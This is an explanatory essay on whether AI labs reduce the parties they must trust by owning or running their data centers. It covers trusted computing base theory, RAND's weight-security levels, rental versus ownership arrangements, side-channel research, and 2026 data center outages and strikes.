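# Do self-owned data centers reduce how many parties an AI lab must trust?

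## The trusted computing base and what it means to trust a data center

A data center is a building that houses computers and the power, cooling and network connections they need. AI labs are companies that develop large AI models. They train and run these models in data centers full of accelerators, which are chips that specialize in the arithmetic AI requires. Some labs own these buildings, while others rent the machines, the building or both from another company.

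Suppose an AI lab sells access to a model that it runs on rented servers. The model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, sit in the memory of several thousand accelerators in a building run by a cloud company. The cloud company's engineers administer the servers and update their software, and its technicians replace broken parts. A contractor guards the doors. Another firm built the hall, another designed the chips, and a utility supplies the electricity. The lab has contracts with a few of these parties and has probably never dealt with the rest, but all of them can harm it in some way. If the lab built and staffed its own data center, which of them would it no longer have to trust?

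Whether owning its data centers reduces how many parties an AI lab must trust depends on what counts as trusting someone. Computer security has used the term "trusted computing base" (TCB) since the 1970s. Here, a system's TCB means everything, people included, whose failure or betrayal could break a stated security property. The engineers who first used the term meant something much narrower, which they hoped to prove correct.

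### A small part that security depends on

In October 1967, a task force began studying how to protect classified information on computers that many people shared remotely (US Department of Defense, *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, 1985). Nobody could check every program on such a machine, so researchers proposed gathering everything that mattered to security into one small part, checking that part thoroughly, and leaving the rest unchecked.

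Nibaldi's (1979) *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, a specification from the research contractor MITRE, defined the TCB as all of an operating system's access control mechanisms. The TCB had to check every attempt to access data, resist tampering, and be simple enough for someone to show that it was correct. If the TCB contains all the security mechanisms, proving that it works also proves that the whole machine obeys the security policy, whatever the other programs do.

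In practice the small part kept growing. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, explained why with the example of a printer queue. The kernel, the core of a secure operating system, enforced a rule that no program working at a high secrecy level may alter a file at a lower one, because that could leak secrets. The program that feeds files to the printer has to read everybody's files, so it works at the highest level. But then it cannot delete the low-level files it has finished printing. Designers gave the program a privilege to break the rule, which meant that it too could leak secrets. Rushby argued that a security proof therefore had to cover every privileged program as well as the kernel. Together, these make up the TCB.

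Rushby proposed giving each user a separate machine, connected only to one shared file server. The walls and cables keep the machines otherwise separate, so the file server is the only component that needs checking. This assumes that someone looks after the walls and cables, which Rushby took for granted.

The Defense Department's 1985 standard, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover, made the idea official. It sorted computer systems into four divisions, from D up to A, and used "TCB" for the security-relevant portions of a system. In the highest-rated systems, most components outside the TCB could be completely untrusted. According to the glossary, a TCB's ability to enforce a policy depends both on its mechanisms and on administrators entering the right settings, such as a user's clearance, so the 1985 standard already involved some trust in people.

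The standard aged quickly. Schaefer, one of its architects, notes in the retrospective *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that its classes addressed standalone computers. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) called it only an interim stage. The department canceled the standard in 2002, according to Wikipedia's article *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, but the term "trusted computing base" remained in use.

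The concept of a trusted computing base (TCB) survived partly because it also worked for networks of machines under different owners. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) described the TCB as the small amount of hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave harmlessly. For example, a reader can fetch a digitally signed message from any disk over any wire and still check who signed it, so the disk and the wire are outside the TCB. Similarly, if a lab encrypts its stored model weights and keeps the key somewhere else, the company that owns the disk is no longer part of the TCB for secrecy. Running the model is harder to protect because ordinary accelerators work on decrypted numbers. Lampson and colleagues add that even "harmless" misbehavior may include denying access that should have been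 granted. The disk's owner could still delete the encrypted weights, for instance.

### Trusted is not the same as trustworthy

In ordinary speech, calling something "trusted" is praise, but in security it means that the thing can harm you. A component is trustworthy if it is unlikely to do so. The Wikipedia article *Trusted computing base* describes the trusted computing base (TCB) as trusted because it has to be, though it may not deserve that trust. A firewall full of bugs is trusted if a network's security depends on it. An honest, careful company with no access to the machines is trustworthy but not trusted in this sense.

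A lab that replaces a cloud company's technicians with its own changes whom it trusts, but owning the data center does not guarantee that the new technicians are more trustworthy.

In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson (2004) wrote that a perfectly trustworthy TCB would need a specification for every component strong enough to enforce the policy, and every component would have to meet its specification. People have seldom attempted this and nearly always accept flaws both in the specifications and in how well components meet them. Lampson concluded that a smaller TCB is better.

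### Trusted for what?

Whether a system is secure depends on what an organization needs from it, so a trusted system "must be trusted for something". In *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* (1990), Lampson compared security with legality. An act that is lawful in Britain may be a crime in the United States, and a system that meets one organization's needs may fail to meet another's.

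The TCB therefore changes when the policy does, even if the equipment stays the same. Lampson's later paper gives an example from an office network. If the policy is only that machines inside may open web pages and nothing outside may connect in, the TCB is the firewall. If the policy also forbids running downloaded programs, the TCB grows to include the web browsers and their settings. Lampson also counts configuration as part of the TCB and expects it to usually be wrong, because less skilled people tend to do it and every installation is different.

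An AI lab cares about at least three properties: secrecy (nobody copies the weights), integrity (nobody alters them), and availability (the service keeps running). The electricity company can stop the service by cutting the power, but it learns nothing about the weights that way. It is therefore in the TCB for availability but not for secrecy, a difference that a single list of trusted parties would obscure.

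Strictly speaking, even an "availability TCB" stretches the term, because the early work was mostly about who may read and change which information. Lampson and colleagues left availability out of their 1992 paper, and Nibaldi's sample policies do not specifically address denial-of-service attacks.

### Why one copy is enough

Secrecy gets most of the attention because losing it is so hard to undo. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, gives the standard account. A model's weights are the product of expensive data, research, and computing time. The computing time reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids those expenses, and only has to work out the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, and pay for the computing to run the model. RAND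 put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and noted that a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

A lab's controls do not apply to a stolen copy of its model's weights. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, that whoever holds stolen weights can remove the safety training the lab added before release. The lab also cannot recall the copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

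Their size makes model weights somewhat harder to steal. Weights for frontier models, the most capable of their day, run to terabytes, so moving them takes time and may attract notice, whereas an engineer can memorize the architecture. But a lab that serves many customers needs its weights in many places, and a thief needs only the worst-protected copy. If a lab trains in its own building but still serves customers from a rented one, it must trust the rented building's operator to keep the weights secret, so that operator stays in the trusted computing base.

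### Trusted against whom?

The attacker matters as much as the property. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They then defined five security levels (SLs), one for each class:

- SL1 can likely thwart amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and attackers who try everything everywhere.
- SL2 can likely thwart most professional but opportunistic attacks of moderate effort.
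- SL3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, among them many intelligence agencies.
- SL5 could plausibly claim to thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The wording is more cautious for the higher levels, and so were the experts. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In mid-2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible. Labs do not publish which level they have reached, but in May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that aims to give US labs the option of SL5, made a personal guess that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

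The scale shows how the TCB depends on the attacker. RAND leaves insiders out of its threat model for SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At SL3, insiders are a main concern, and the lab also has to monitor and secure its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. The analysis therefore covers a disgruntled technician at SL3 but not at SL2, even if the technician has the same access at both levels.

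RAND's security levels cover only the theft of weights. They don't measure whether a lab could detect tampering or keep its service running, and Thiergart thinks the danger of sabotage is growing as rival countries' models become equally capable.

### From code to companies

Nibaldi's 1979 specification deliberately leaves people out. It covers hardware and software and refers readers elsewhere for physical, administrative and personnel measures. That scope suits an operating system, but it omits much of what a lab worries about in a rented building. Lampson also set human and physical security aside, though he conceded that bribing an insider is very often the easiest way into a system. Gribble (2001), in slides for a University of Washington course, defined the TCB more broadly as the hardware, software and "wetware" that you trust with your secrets. For someone typing a password, that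 list begins with the manufacturer of the keyboard.

The term "trusted computing base" becomes much less precise once it covers firms and their staff. A traffic light example in Lampson's 1990 paper shows why. The policy for the junction is that cars must not collide, and the model for the light is that it never shows green in two conflicting directions. An engineer can prove that the light meets this specification, but nobody can prove that drivers will see the light and obey it. A light stuck on red in every direction meets its specification, but cars can still collide if drivers lose patience and ignore it.

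A cloud company consists mostly of people, and it has no specification that anyone could check its conduct against. Its contracts set out what it owes customers and what it pays if it fails, but they don't specify how it will behave. It is also unclear who counts as part of the company, such as the agency that supplies its night-shift technicians or the government that can order it to hand over data. And the company changes constantly as people join, leave and get promoted, while code stays the same until someone edits it. Counting companies and people as trusted parties is still useful, because a lab that counted only code would leave out the people most able to steal its weights. But a "trusted party" is a less precise unit than a "trusted component", so anyone who claims that a trusted computing base (TCB) has shrunk needs to specify which they are counting.

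### Three things that "smaller" can mean

A lab can count the parties (separate organizations) it trusts, count the people and components that could cause the property to fail, or estimate how likely any failure is. A decrease in one of these measures does not necessarily mean a decrease in the others.

Suppose 200 people at a cloud company and 50 at the lab can reach the weights. If the lab moves to its own building and hires 100 people with the same kind of access, it would trust one party fewer, and the number of people with access would fall from 250 to 150. If running the site takes 300 hires instead, the lab would still trust one party fewer, but the number of people with access would rise to 350. The chance of a theft can't be read from either count, because it also depends on how well the lab vets the new hires, what each can do alone and who is trying to recruit them. Estimating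 that chance also requires assumptions about whether the failures are independent.

Experts disagree even about how much the number of people with access matters. Some experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a lab drastically cuts the number of people authorized to access them, perhaps to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested letting people use the weights through narrow software interfaces that make copying difficult, which lowers the risk from each person without reducing the number of people with access. RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer is meant to make a successful theft less likely, but it also adds equipment that someone must build and maintain.

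A lab ultimately cares about the likelihood of failure, which is the hardest of the three to measure. Lampson wrote in 1990 that attempts to quantify many different risks, each improbable and very costly, had not succeeded. An auditor can at least count the parties and, with more effort, the people.

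## Who controls what, from public cloud to self-run campus

To count the people a lab trusts, an auditor must first learn who does what in the data center, not just who owns it. "Owning a data center" can mean holding any of at least six kinds of control, and a different company may hold each one.

### Six separate controls

Whoever owns the land and building decides who may enter, but a lease normally passes that decision to the tenant. The landlord often keeps a right to enter for inspections and emergencies.

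Several companies usually share control of the power supply. A utility brings electricity to the site, another company may run the transformers and backup generators, and some sites have their own power plant. A lab can pay for all of this without controlling it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes planned sites with their own gas-fired generation, where Anthropic will pay for the fuel. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a power contract for a colocation provider, a company that rents out space, power and cooling for customers' own servers. Neither commitment by itself lets Anthropic's staff operate the generators.

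The servers and chips may belong to a company that never touches them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes this arrangement for some of the TPUs (Google's accelerator chips) that Anthropic uses. AI XPV Platform, a company set up for this one transaction, borrows from investors, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The racks serve as collateral if Anthropic stops paying. A financing company like this has a claim on the hardware but no obvious need to log in to it. Its claim would matter to security mainly after a default, when a lab would want to erase any storage drives before the racks left the building.

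Management software installs operating systems, updates firmware (the code built into the hardware), restarts failed machines and assigns work to the rest. The operator is the organization that uses this software to administer the servers day to day, whether or not it owns them. More than one organization can have administrator access to the same server. For example, a lab may control the operating system while another company controls the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the server's board that can manage the server even when the server is switched off.

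Whoever employs the guards, electricians and technicians decides how to vet them and what work to give them. A large site needs many such workers. OpenAI (2026) expects a campus in Pike County, Ohio, to create 2,500 long-term operating jobs. Most of these workers will probably never have an administrator's password, but some will have physical access to servers.

The last control is over the keys that unlock encrypted weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* shows how a lab could separate this control from the others when its model runs on machines that another company operates. The operator runs the physical servers, updates their firmware and manages the network. A separate key-release authority holds the rules for handing out keys, and by default it does not administer the servers. It releases a key only after the hardware provides an attestation, a signed statement of what the hardware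 is and what software it has loaded. The weights then become readable only inside a protected part of the machine that the operator's normal tools cannot inspect.

This arrangement removes the operator's administrators from the trusted computing base for secrecy only if the protected hardware works as intended, and NVIDIA excludes physical attacks from the threats it covers. It also adds whoever administers the key release to that trusted base.

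### Renting the machines

Most contracts between labs and data center companies are confidential, and any of them can depart from industry custom on who may enter a room or open a server. These customs also differ considerably between arrangements.

In a shared public cloud, the lab rents machines from a hyperscaler, a company that runs cloud data centers at the largest scale. The hyperscaler typically divides its physical servers into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The lab's engineers administer the lab's virtual machines, while the hyperscaler's engineers administer the physical servers they run on. Only the hyperscaler's staff and contractors enter the server hall or replace parts, and customers seldom learn which server they are using. Either side can end the contract as its terms allow, and the hyperscaler can usually suspend an account that breaks its rules.

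Anthropic's main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. All three also compete with Anthropic, which warns in its prospectus that they could put their own computing needs first. Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across suppliers, so its service depends less on any one of them. But this also places the model weights with more suppliers, which makes them harder to keep secret.

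A cloud provider can also dedicate a whole campus to one lab. This removes the risk that another customer breaks out of its own virtual machine and into the lab's. The lab may also have enough bargaining power to ask for extra locks or a shorter list of approved technicians. But the provider still administers the physical machines, employs the people who work in the data hall and replaces the parts.

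The nearest current example is probably Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center whose computing capacity Anthropic leases (ServeTheHome, *Anthropic Signs SpaceX Colossus 1 Data Center to Boost Capacity*). A lab with a data center to itself can still lose access to it. Either company may end the May 2026 agreements on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026).

Bare-metal rental gives the lab more control over the software. The usual supplier is a neocloud, a newer company that mainly rents out AI accelerators. It provides whole physical servers with no virtual machines in between, so the lab's engineers administer each server's operating system directly. The neocloud normally keeps control of the management controllers and much of the network, because it needs them to repair the machines and prepare them for the next customer. Its technicians replace parts. If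 it rents its building, the landlord's staff may also be able to enter.

Deutscher (2026) reported Nscale's multibillion-dollar deal with Anthropic in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*. The deal probably belongs in this group, though Nscale may be doing more of the administration than "bare metal" suggests.

### Renting the building

With colocation, the lab brings servers it owns or leases and rents the space, power and cooling. It holds every administrator's login, while the facility company employs the guards and runs the badge system. Customers commonly lock their servers in a cage or private room, but the facility company keeps some way in so it can reach a fire or a leaking pipe. When a part fails, the lab can send its own technician or pay for "remote hands", facility staff who do physical work for customers on request. Either side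 can end the contract under its terms, and the lab must then move its equipment out. The facility company can typically also cut off a customer that stops paying.

One of the Anthropic arrangements listed in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, may be a very large version of this. TeraWulf, a data center developer, is leasing out roughly 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky for twenty years.

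A lab with enough money can have a developer construct a building to the lab's design, lease it for many years and have a contractor operate it. The lab then influences things a colocation customer has to accept, such as where the walls and doors go. The contractor's staff enter the hall and replace parts, and they may also have administrator logins. Anthropic's sites in Texas and New York with the neocloud Fluidstack are the best-known example; Anthropic describes them as "custom built" for it.

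According to Lockwood, Anthropic's partner Fluidstack leases land and power from a third party, such as Hut 8, which also constructs the building. Fluidstack installs and operates the accelerators, networks and storage, and Anthropic runs its work on them. Google has agreed to cover the lease if Fluidstack cannot pay. This makes Google important to the project's finances but does not give its staff access to the data hall.

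Lockwood puts a question mark after Fluidstack's role with the hardware, the most important entry for security. If Fluidstack only maintains the building and replaces broken parts, Anthropic's own engineers could hold all the logins. If it also runs the networks and storage, its engineers need logins too. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic's prospectus describes Fluidstack as a provider of "data center development and operations services", which fits both possibilities.

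The lab can also lease the building and run it with its own staff. It then decides who logs in, who enters the hall and who repairs the machines, and it can escort the chip maker's technicians. The landlord keeps a limited right of entry and can end the lease if the lab breaks its terms. In June 2026, Anthropic was planning to lease and manage its own data centers and had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements, according to The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026). By October, however, Forlini was describing a program in which Anthropic's partners would manage the data centers. Anthropic may still run some sites itself, but so far that is only a reported plan.

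### Owning and running the campus

A lab that owns its campus and runs it with its own staff has no landlord and no outside operator. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and also rents out computing capacity, was training Grok 5 at its Colossus II site in May 2026, according to the prospectus that Willison quotes. A lab that runs its own campus still depends on contracts that others can end, such as those for electricity and warranty repairs. If it borrowed to build the campus, its lenders may have a claim on the property.

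SpaceX also rents some of Colossus II's capacity to Anthropic. Because the campus is self-run for one lab and rented for another, a security assessment has to specify which lab it covers.

The table shows the usual position in each arrangement. "Provider" means the company that rents out the machines, and "either side" means the lab or the other company can end the contract as its terms allow.

| Arrangement | Who owns the building and servers | Who can log in as administrator | Who can enter the server hall | Who can replace a part | Who can end the contract |
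|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared public cloud | Provider, sometimes with a landlord for the building | Provider on the physical servers; lab inside its virtual machines | Provider's staff and contractors | Provider | Either side; provider can also suspend the account |
| Provider's campus dedicated to one lab | Provider, sometimes with a landlord for the building | Provider on the physical servers; lab on the machines assigned to it | Provider's staff and contractors; lab by agreement | Provider | Either side |
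| Bare-metal rental from a neocloud | Neocloud owns or leases the servers; often a landlord owns the building | Lab on the operating system; neocloud on the management controllers | Staff of the neocloud and of any landlord | Neocloud | Either side |
| Colocation | Facility company owns or leases the building; lab owns or leases the servers | Lab | Facility staff; lab's staff under the facility's rules | Lab, or facility staff at its request | Either side; facility company can also cut off service |
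| Building to the lab's design, run by a contractor | Landlord owns the building; lab, contractor or a finance company owns the servers | Lab, contractor or both | Contractor's staff; landlord's in some cases; lab's by agreement | Contractor | Landlord for the lease; lab or contractor for the operating contract |
| Leased building run by the lab | Landlord owns the building; lab or a finance company owns the servers | Lab | Lab's staff and visitors it admits; landlord in limited cases | Lab, or a vendor it admits | Landlord or lab, under the lease |
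| Campus owned and run by the lab | Lab, sometimes with lenders holding a claim | Lab | Lab's staff and visitors it admits | Lab, or a vendor it admits | No landlord or outside operator; utilities and vendors can end their own contracts |

### Legal title and day-to-day control

Owning a data center is different from operating it. Here, a data center is self-owned if the lab holds legal title to the building, the hardware or both. It is self-operated if the lab's own staff administer the machines and decide who may access them.

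A lab can own its servers without controlling access to them. In colocation, the facility company's engineers can reach servers the lab owns. The contract probably forbids them to open the lab's cage without permission, which gives the lab grounds to sue if they do but doesn't physically stop them. Locks, cameras and seals that show tampering help more, provided that the people they are meant to watch don't also maintain them. An auditor counting who belongs in the TCB has to consider what people are able to do as well as what they are allowed to do.

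Company announcements often leave unclear who controls what, partly because "operate" can refer to the building or to the computers. In June 2026, before OpenAI had signed for the Ohio campus, Reuters' *OpenAI weighs leasing Ohio data center with Nvidia backing, The Information reports* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI would control the equipment. In August, OpenAI announced that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, would "build, own, and operate the data center" and that OpenAI would be the customer. Both accounts could be right if SB Energy runs the power and cooling while OpenAI runs the servers. The terms might also have changed over the summer. If SB Energy only runs the building, its staff could cut the power or physically reach the servers, but they would have no administrator login. OpenAI would have to trust SB Energy's engineers with that access too if the company also administers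 the servers.

The names of a site's owners can mislead in the same way. Macquarie (2026) announced a new company, Theseus Infrastructure, that will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Funds run by Macquarie Asset Management will own it together with GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. Even for someone worried about foreign governments, secrecy depends more on whom Theseus employs and what access they have than on GIC's stake. Investors don't automatically get access to the server hall, which technicians may need to do their jobs.

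A tenant can also hold more control than an owner. Suppose one lab leases an empty building for 15 years, installs its own servers and locks, and hires its own administrators, guards and technicians. A second lab owns its land, building and servers but pays a contractor to run the whole site. The tenant decides who logs in, enters the hall and replaces parts, though the landlord keeps a limited right of entry. The second lab has the contractor's employees logging in, entering the hall and replacing parts every day. If the two labs are equally careful in other respects, the tenant has fewer outsiders to trust with its weights.

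As the owner, the second lab can change this by dismissing the contractor, replacing the locks and hiring its own staff without asking a landlord. The tenant has less freedom to remodel the building and may have to leave when the lease ends, so the owner may well be in the stronger position for availability over decades. For secrecy, however, the right to replace a contractor helps only if the lab uses it in time. Hiring and training a new workforce for a large site could take months, during which the contractor's staff would still have access to the weights.

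## Who can read the weights and who can only stop the machines

A data center needs power, cooling, network links, land and money, and a lab usually gets each from a different outside party. Almost any of these parties could halt the machines, but far fewer could copy the weights.

The table sorts the parties by confidentiality, integrity and availability. It assumes the lab encrypts its stored files and network traffic with keys it controls, and none of these parties can log in to the servers.

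| Party | Could it copy the weights? | Could it alter a model or training run? | Could it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric utility | Not normally | Only by interrupting a run | Yes, unless backup power takes over |
| Gas supplier | No | Only by interrupting a run | Yes, if the site's generators burn its gas |
| Water utility or cooling contractor | Not normally, though a contractor may enter the hall | Only by slowing or interrupting a run | Yes, because the machines overheat |
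| Fiber carrier | No | No, because the receiver can detect changes | It can cut off customers, but a training run inside one building can continue |
| Landlord | Possibly, if its staff can reach the servers | Possibly, for the same reason | Yes |
| Lender | Not normally, though it may claim the hardware after a default | No | Yes, after a default |
| Local government | Not through permits, though police may be able to seize equipment | Not normally | Yes, by closing a site or cutting its power in an emergency |

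Companies that supply only power, water or fuel cannot change a model in a way they choose. To plant a hidden behavior, an attacker has to alter the weights or the training data, which takes access to the servers or storage. A power cut stops a training run, and the lab restarts it from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Poor cooling can do less obvious damage, because every training step waits for the slowest accelerator (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*), so one overheated chip can slow the whole run.

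### What a power company can learn

An electric utility is normally outside the TCB for secrecy because its engineers have no access to the servers. But they can measure how much power the site draws and infer something about the work the servers are doing.

Training a large model typically keeps thousands of accelerators at or near full power for several days to several months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). The load from serving customers rises and falls with their requests. An AI site's power draw can also change by megawatts within a second, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026). Training causes such changes regularly because, about once a second, the accelerators finish a burst of calculation and then draw less power while they exchange results.

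Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a meter at the facility's power input could pick up this rhythm. They wanted to help inspectors check compliance with AI agreements, but a utility could take the same measurement. With at least two readings a second, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator could hide a run in many five-minute windows by greatly varying the work in each step, but in small-scale training this took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

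Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data and note that other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Many billing meters record usage only about every 15 minutes, which is far too slow, but a utility could install a faster one.

A utility might learn when a lab is training, for how long and roughly at what scale. A rival might pay for that information, but it doesn't include the weights. A lab that wants to keep its training schedule secret has to trust the utility not to reveal it, even if it doesn't have to trust the utility with the model.

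### Leaks through power lines

An attacker who has already put malware on a computer can use its power cable to send data out. Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018), in *PowerHammer*, wrote a program that switched a processor between busy and idle, at one frequency for a 1 and another for a 0. They clamped a sensor around the power line, and a laptop decoded the changes in current. The program didn't need administrator privileges. The table gives the rates they measured and how long sending one terabyte would take at each, since frontier weights run to terabytes.

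| Where the sensor was | Computer | Measured rate | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the line feeding the computer | Desktop PC | 1,000 bits per second, no errors | About 250 years |
| On the line feeding the computer | Server | 100 bits per second, no errors | About 2,500 years |
| At the main electrical panel | Desktop PC | 10 bits per second, 4.2% errors | About 25,000 years |

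This method is too slow to steal a frontier model, but it could leak an encryption key, which is much smaller. The desktop PC managed 3 bits per second without errors at the main panel, and at that rate a 256-bit key would take less than two minutes. A thief who had already copied the encrypted weights from somewhere else could then use the key to read them.

Even this would be hard for a utility. It would need an accomplice or a hacker to install the malware, and the main panel is usually on the customer's side of the meter. Guri and colleagues found much more noise from other equipment at the panel than on the computer's own line, and their panel served only a lab with some desktop PCs, network equipment, lights and a TV. A hall full of accelerators would probably be far noisier. Someone who can put a sensor inside a rack has a better chance, and the sensor could be built into the equipment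 before it arrives. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the US policy institute IAPS, warns that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation.

### Leaks through radio emissions

Chips give off weak radio waves as they work, even without malware. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (*Kraken*, 2026) measured these waves from an RTX 4090 gaming graphics card while it ran a small language model with about a billion weights. They placed an antenna 25 centimeters from the chip, and then 100 centimeters away behind a pane of glass.

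To recover a weight, the attacker must know the model's inputs. For each possible value of the weight, the attacker predicts how the chip's power use would vary across those inputs. The value whose predictions best match the recorded signal is probably the right one. The correct value ranked near the top at a distance of 100 centimeters, but the test was much easier than a real theft. The researchers assumed they already knew seven neighboring weights, which left 5,106 candidates for the eighth, and they used 2 million recordings.

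Without that assumption, Horvath and colleagues estimate that an attacker might have to consider up to 2^44 (about 18 trillion) combinations for every weight. They say the attack is not yet practical at a distance, and they give no rate for extracting a whole model. They also expect metal shielding to stop it, though only the strictest facility designs call for shielding.

An antenna one meter from a chip is inside the server hall, so at the distances in this experiment, radio leakage is a reason to worry about technicians, visitors and hidden devices, but hardly about the power company. Better antennas may work from farther away, and data center accelerators could leak more or less than a gaming card. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such measurements, and says the hardware is difficult for independent researchers to study because its designs are secret.

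### Building controls that share a network with servers

Cooling companies and electrical contractors often need remote access to the equipment they maintain. Small industrial computers control the pumps, chillers and circuit breakers, and a contractor may log in to them from its own office to diagnose a fault. A hacker who steals that login can switch off the cooling and force the servers to shut down, but can't use it to reach the weights as long as the building's control network has no path to the servers.

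Operators have practical reasons to connect a building's control systems to its computers. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) describes management software that takes readings from both to find racks with spare capacity and work out how much power the servers need. A hacker who gets into a chiller through a cooling contractor's poor security might be able to take over this software, use its connection to reach a server's management controller, and from there try to control the server that holds the weights. Each step requires a further weakness, such as a reused password or an open connection.

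This route is hypothetical, but attackers do break into these suppliers. In 2024, a ransomware attack on Bender, a German supplier of data center power equipment, gave hackers access to account and banking data. Lee reports that the incident also affected a data center's power and operations. Neither effect amounts to reading a customer's servers. A lab can reduce the risk by keeping the networks separate or by sending building readings over a one-way link. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from a US think tank, lists building equipment among the targets that matter more as attackers become more sophisticated.

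### When a shutdown brings in outsiders

A party that can only stop the machines may still help someone else get to the weights. Suppose a sudden loss of power damages a site's cooling system during a training run. The accelerators lose the contents of their memory, and the lab's engineers need to restore the run from its checkpoints. FAI points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model.

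A shutdown that damages a data hall can bring other people close to the weights, even if the utility that caused it learns nothing about them. With customers waiting, engineers may copy checkpoints to another site, perhaps one they would normally consider too insecure. The damaged hall also needs electricians, pump mechanics and the manufacturers' repair crews. Security staff who usually take days to vet a visitor may let these workers in within the hour, and one of them could be working for an attacker.

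An outage can help someone steal the weights if the lab's recovery plan is weak. It is much less useful to a thief if the lab has vetted several repair companies in advance, keeps its checkpoints encrypted, and requires the same approvals in an emergency as on any other day. Most labs would be reluctant to enforce these rules while an expensive cluster sits idle.

### Why fiber carriers can handle the weights without reading them

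A fiber carrier, unlike a power utility, may well handle the weights, because a lab that trains a model in one building and serves it from several others has to send the weights between them. As with an encrypted disk, the lab can remove the carrier from the TCB for secrecy by encrypting the traffic before it leaves one site and decrypting it only at the other. This also removes the carrier from the TCB for integrity, because the receiving computer can detect any alteration, but the carrier can still cut the connection.

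How well encryption protects traffic over a fiber link depends on who controls the equipment at each end. If a cloud operator's equipment does the encrypting, the operator may be able to read the traffic even though the carrier can't. Someone with access to the fiber could also store the encrypted traffic and try to decrypt it later, though by then the model may have lost much of its value.

Even when traffic is encrypted, a carrier can usually see which sites are communicating, when, and how much data they send. A transfer of several terabytes from a training site to several serving sites could mean that a new model is about to be released. Daily volumes give a rough idea of how many people use the service. If a chatbot sends its answers a few words at a time, the size and timing of the packets may also reveal something about each answer's length. A lab can hide some of this by sending dummy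 data, but that uses up capacity it pays for.

A thief who already has access to the servers can also send data out over the fiber. At 10 gigabits per second, a terabyte takes about 13 minutes, compared with centuries over a power cable. Whoever controls the servers and the outgoing connection is responsible for preventing that theft, and the carrier need not be involved.

### Outages in 2026

Outages in 2026 show that availability often depends on something other than the utility. In October, an underground cable fault cut the main power supply to a Google data center in London, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). The German report *Google Cloud* (2026) explains that the backup generators did not start because a badly configured controller failed to check both the voltage and the position of a circuit breaker. Google's services had problems for about six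 hours, partly because storage took time to recover and the neighboring zones that took over the work became overloaded.

Cooling can fail too. In July, ServerNews' *Зона недоступности* (2026) reported that a Google Cloud zone in the Netherlands had problems for 14 hours and 55 minutes after power and cooling failures. In November, CoreWeave powered down some of its computing capacity to reduce heat after a cooling fault, according to outages.live's *CoreWeave* (2026). DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* uses data from an incident register, but the number of data centers has also grown, so the risk at each site may have risen by less.

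Haranas attributes the year's major cloud outages mostly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling. A Microsoft outage in November lasted more than 24 hours and affected OpenAI, Anthropic and many others. Microsoft traced it to a network upgrade and a hidden software bug. Owning the building would not by itself protect a lab from such mistakes.

### Strikes on data centers

The Gulf strikes of March 2026 did far more lasting damage. On March 1, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reported that "objects" had hit a data center in the United Arab Emirates and caused a fire (404 Media, *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*). AWS soon confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities there and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

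Firefighters then cut the power to one of the UAE buildings, including its generators, according to Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted* (2026). Backup power doesn't help when a fire department needs the electricity off. AWS also reported structural damage and water damage from firefighting. Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026) reported that drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March.

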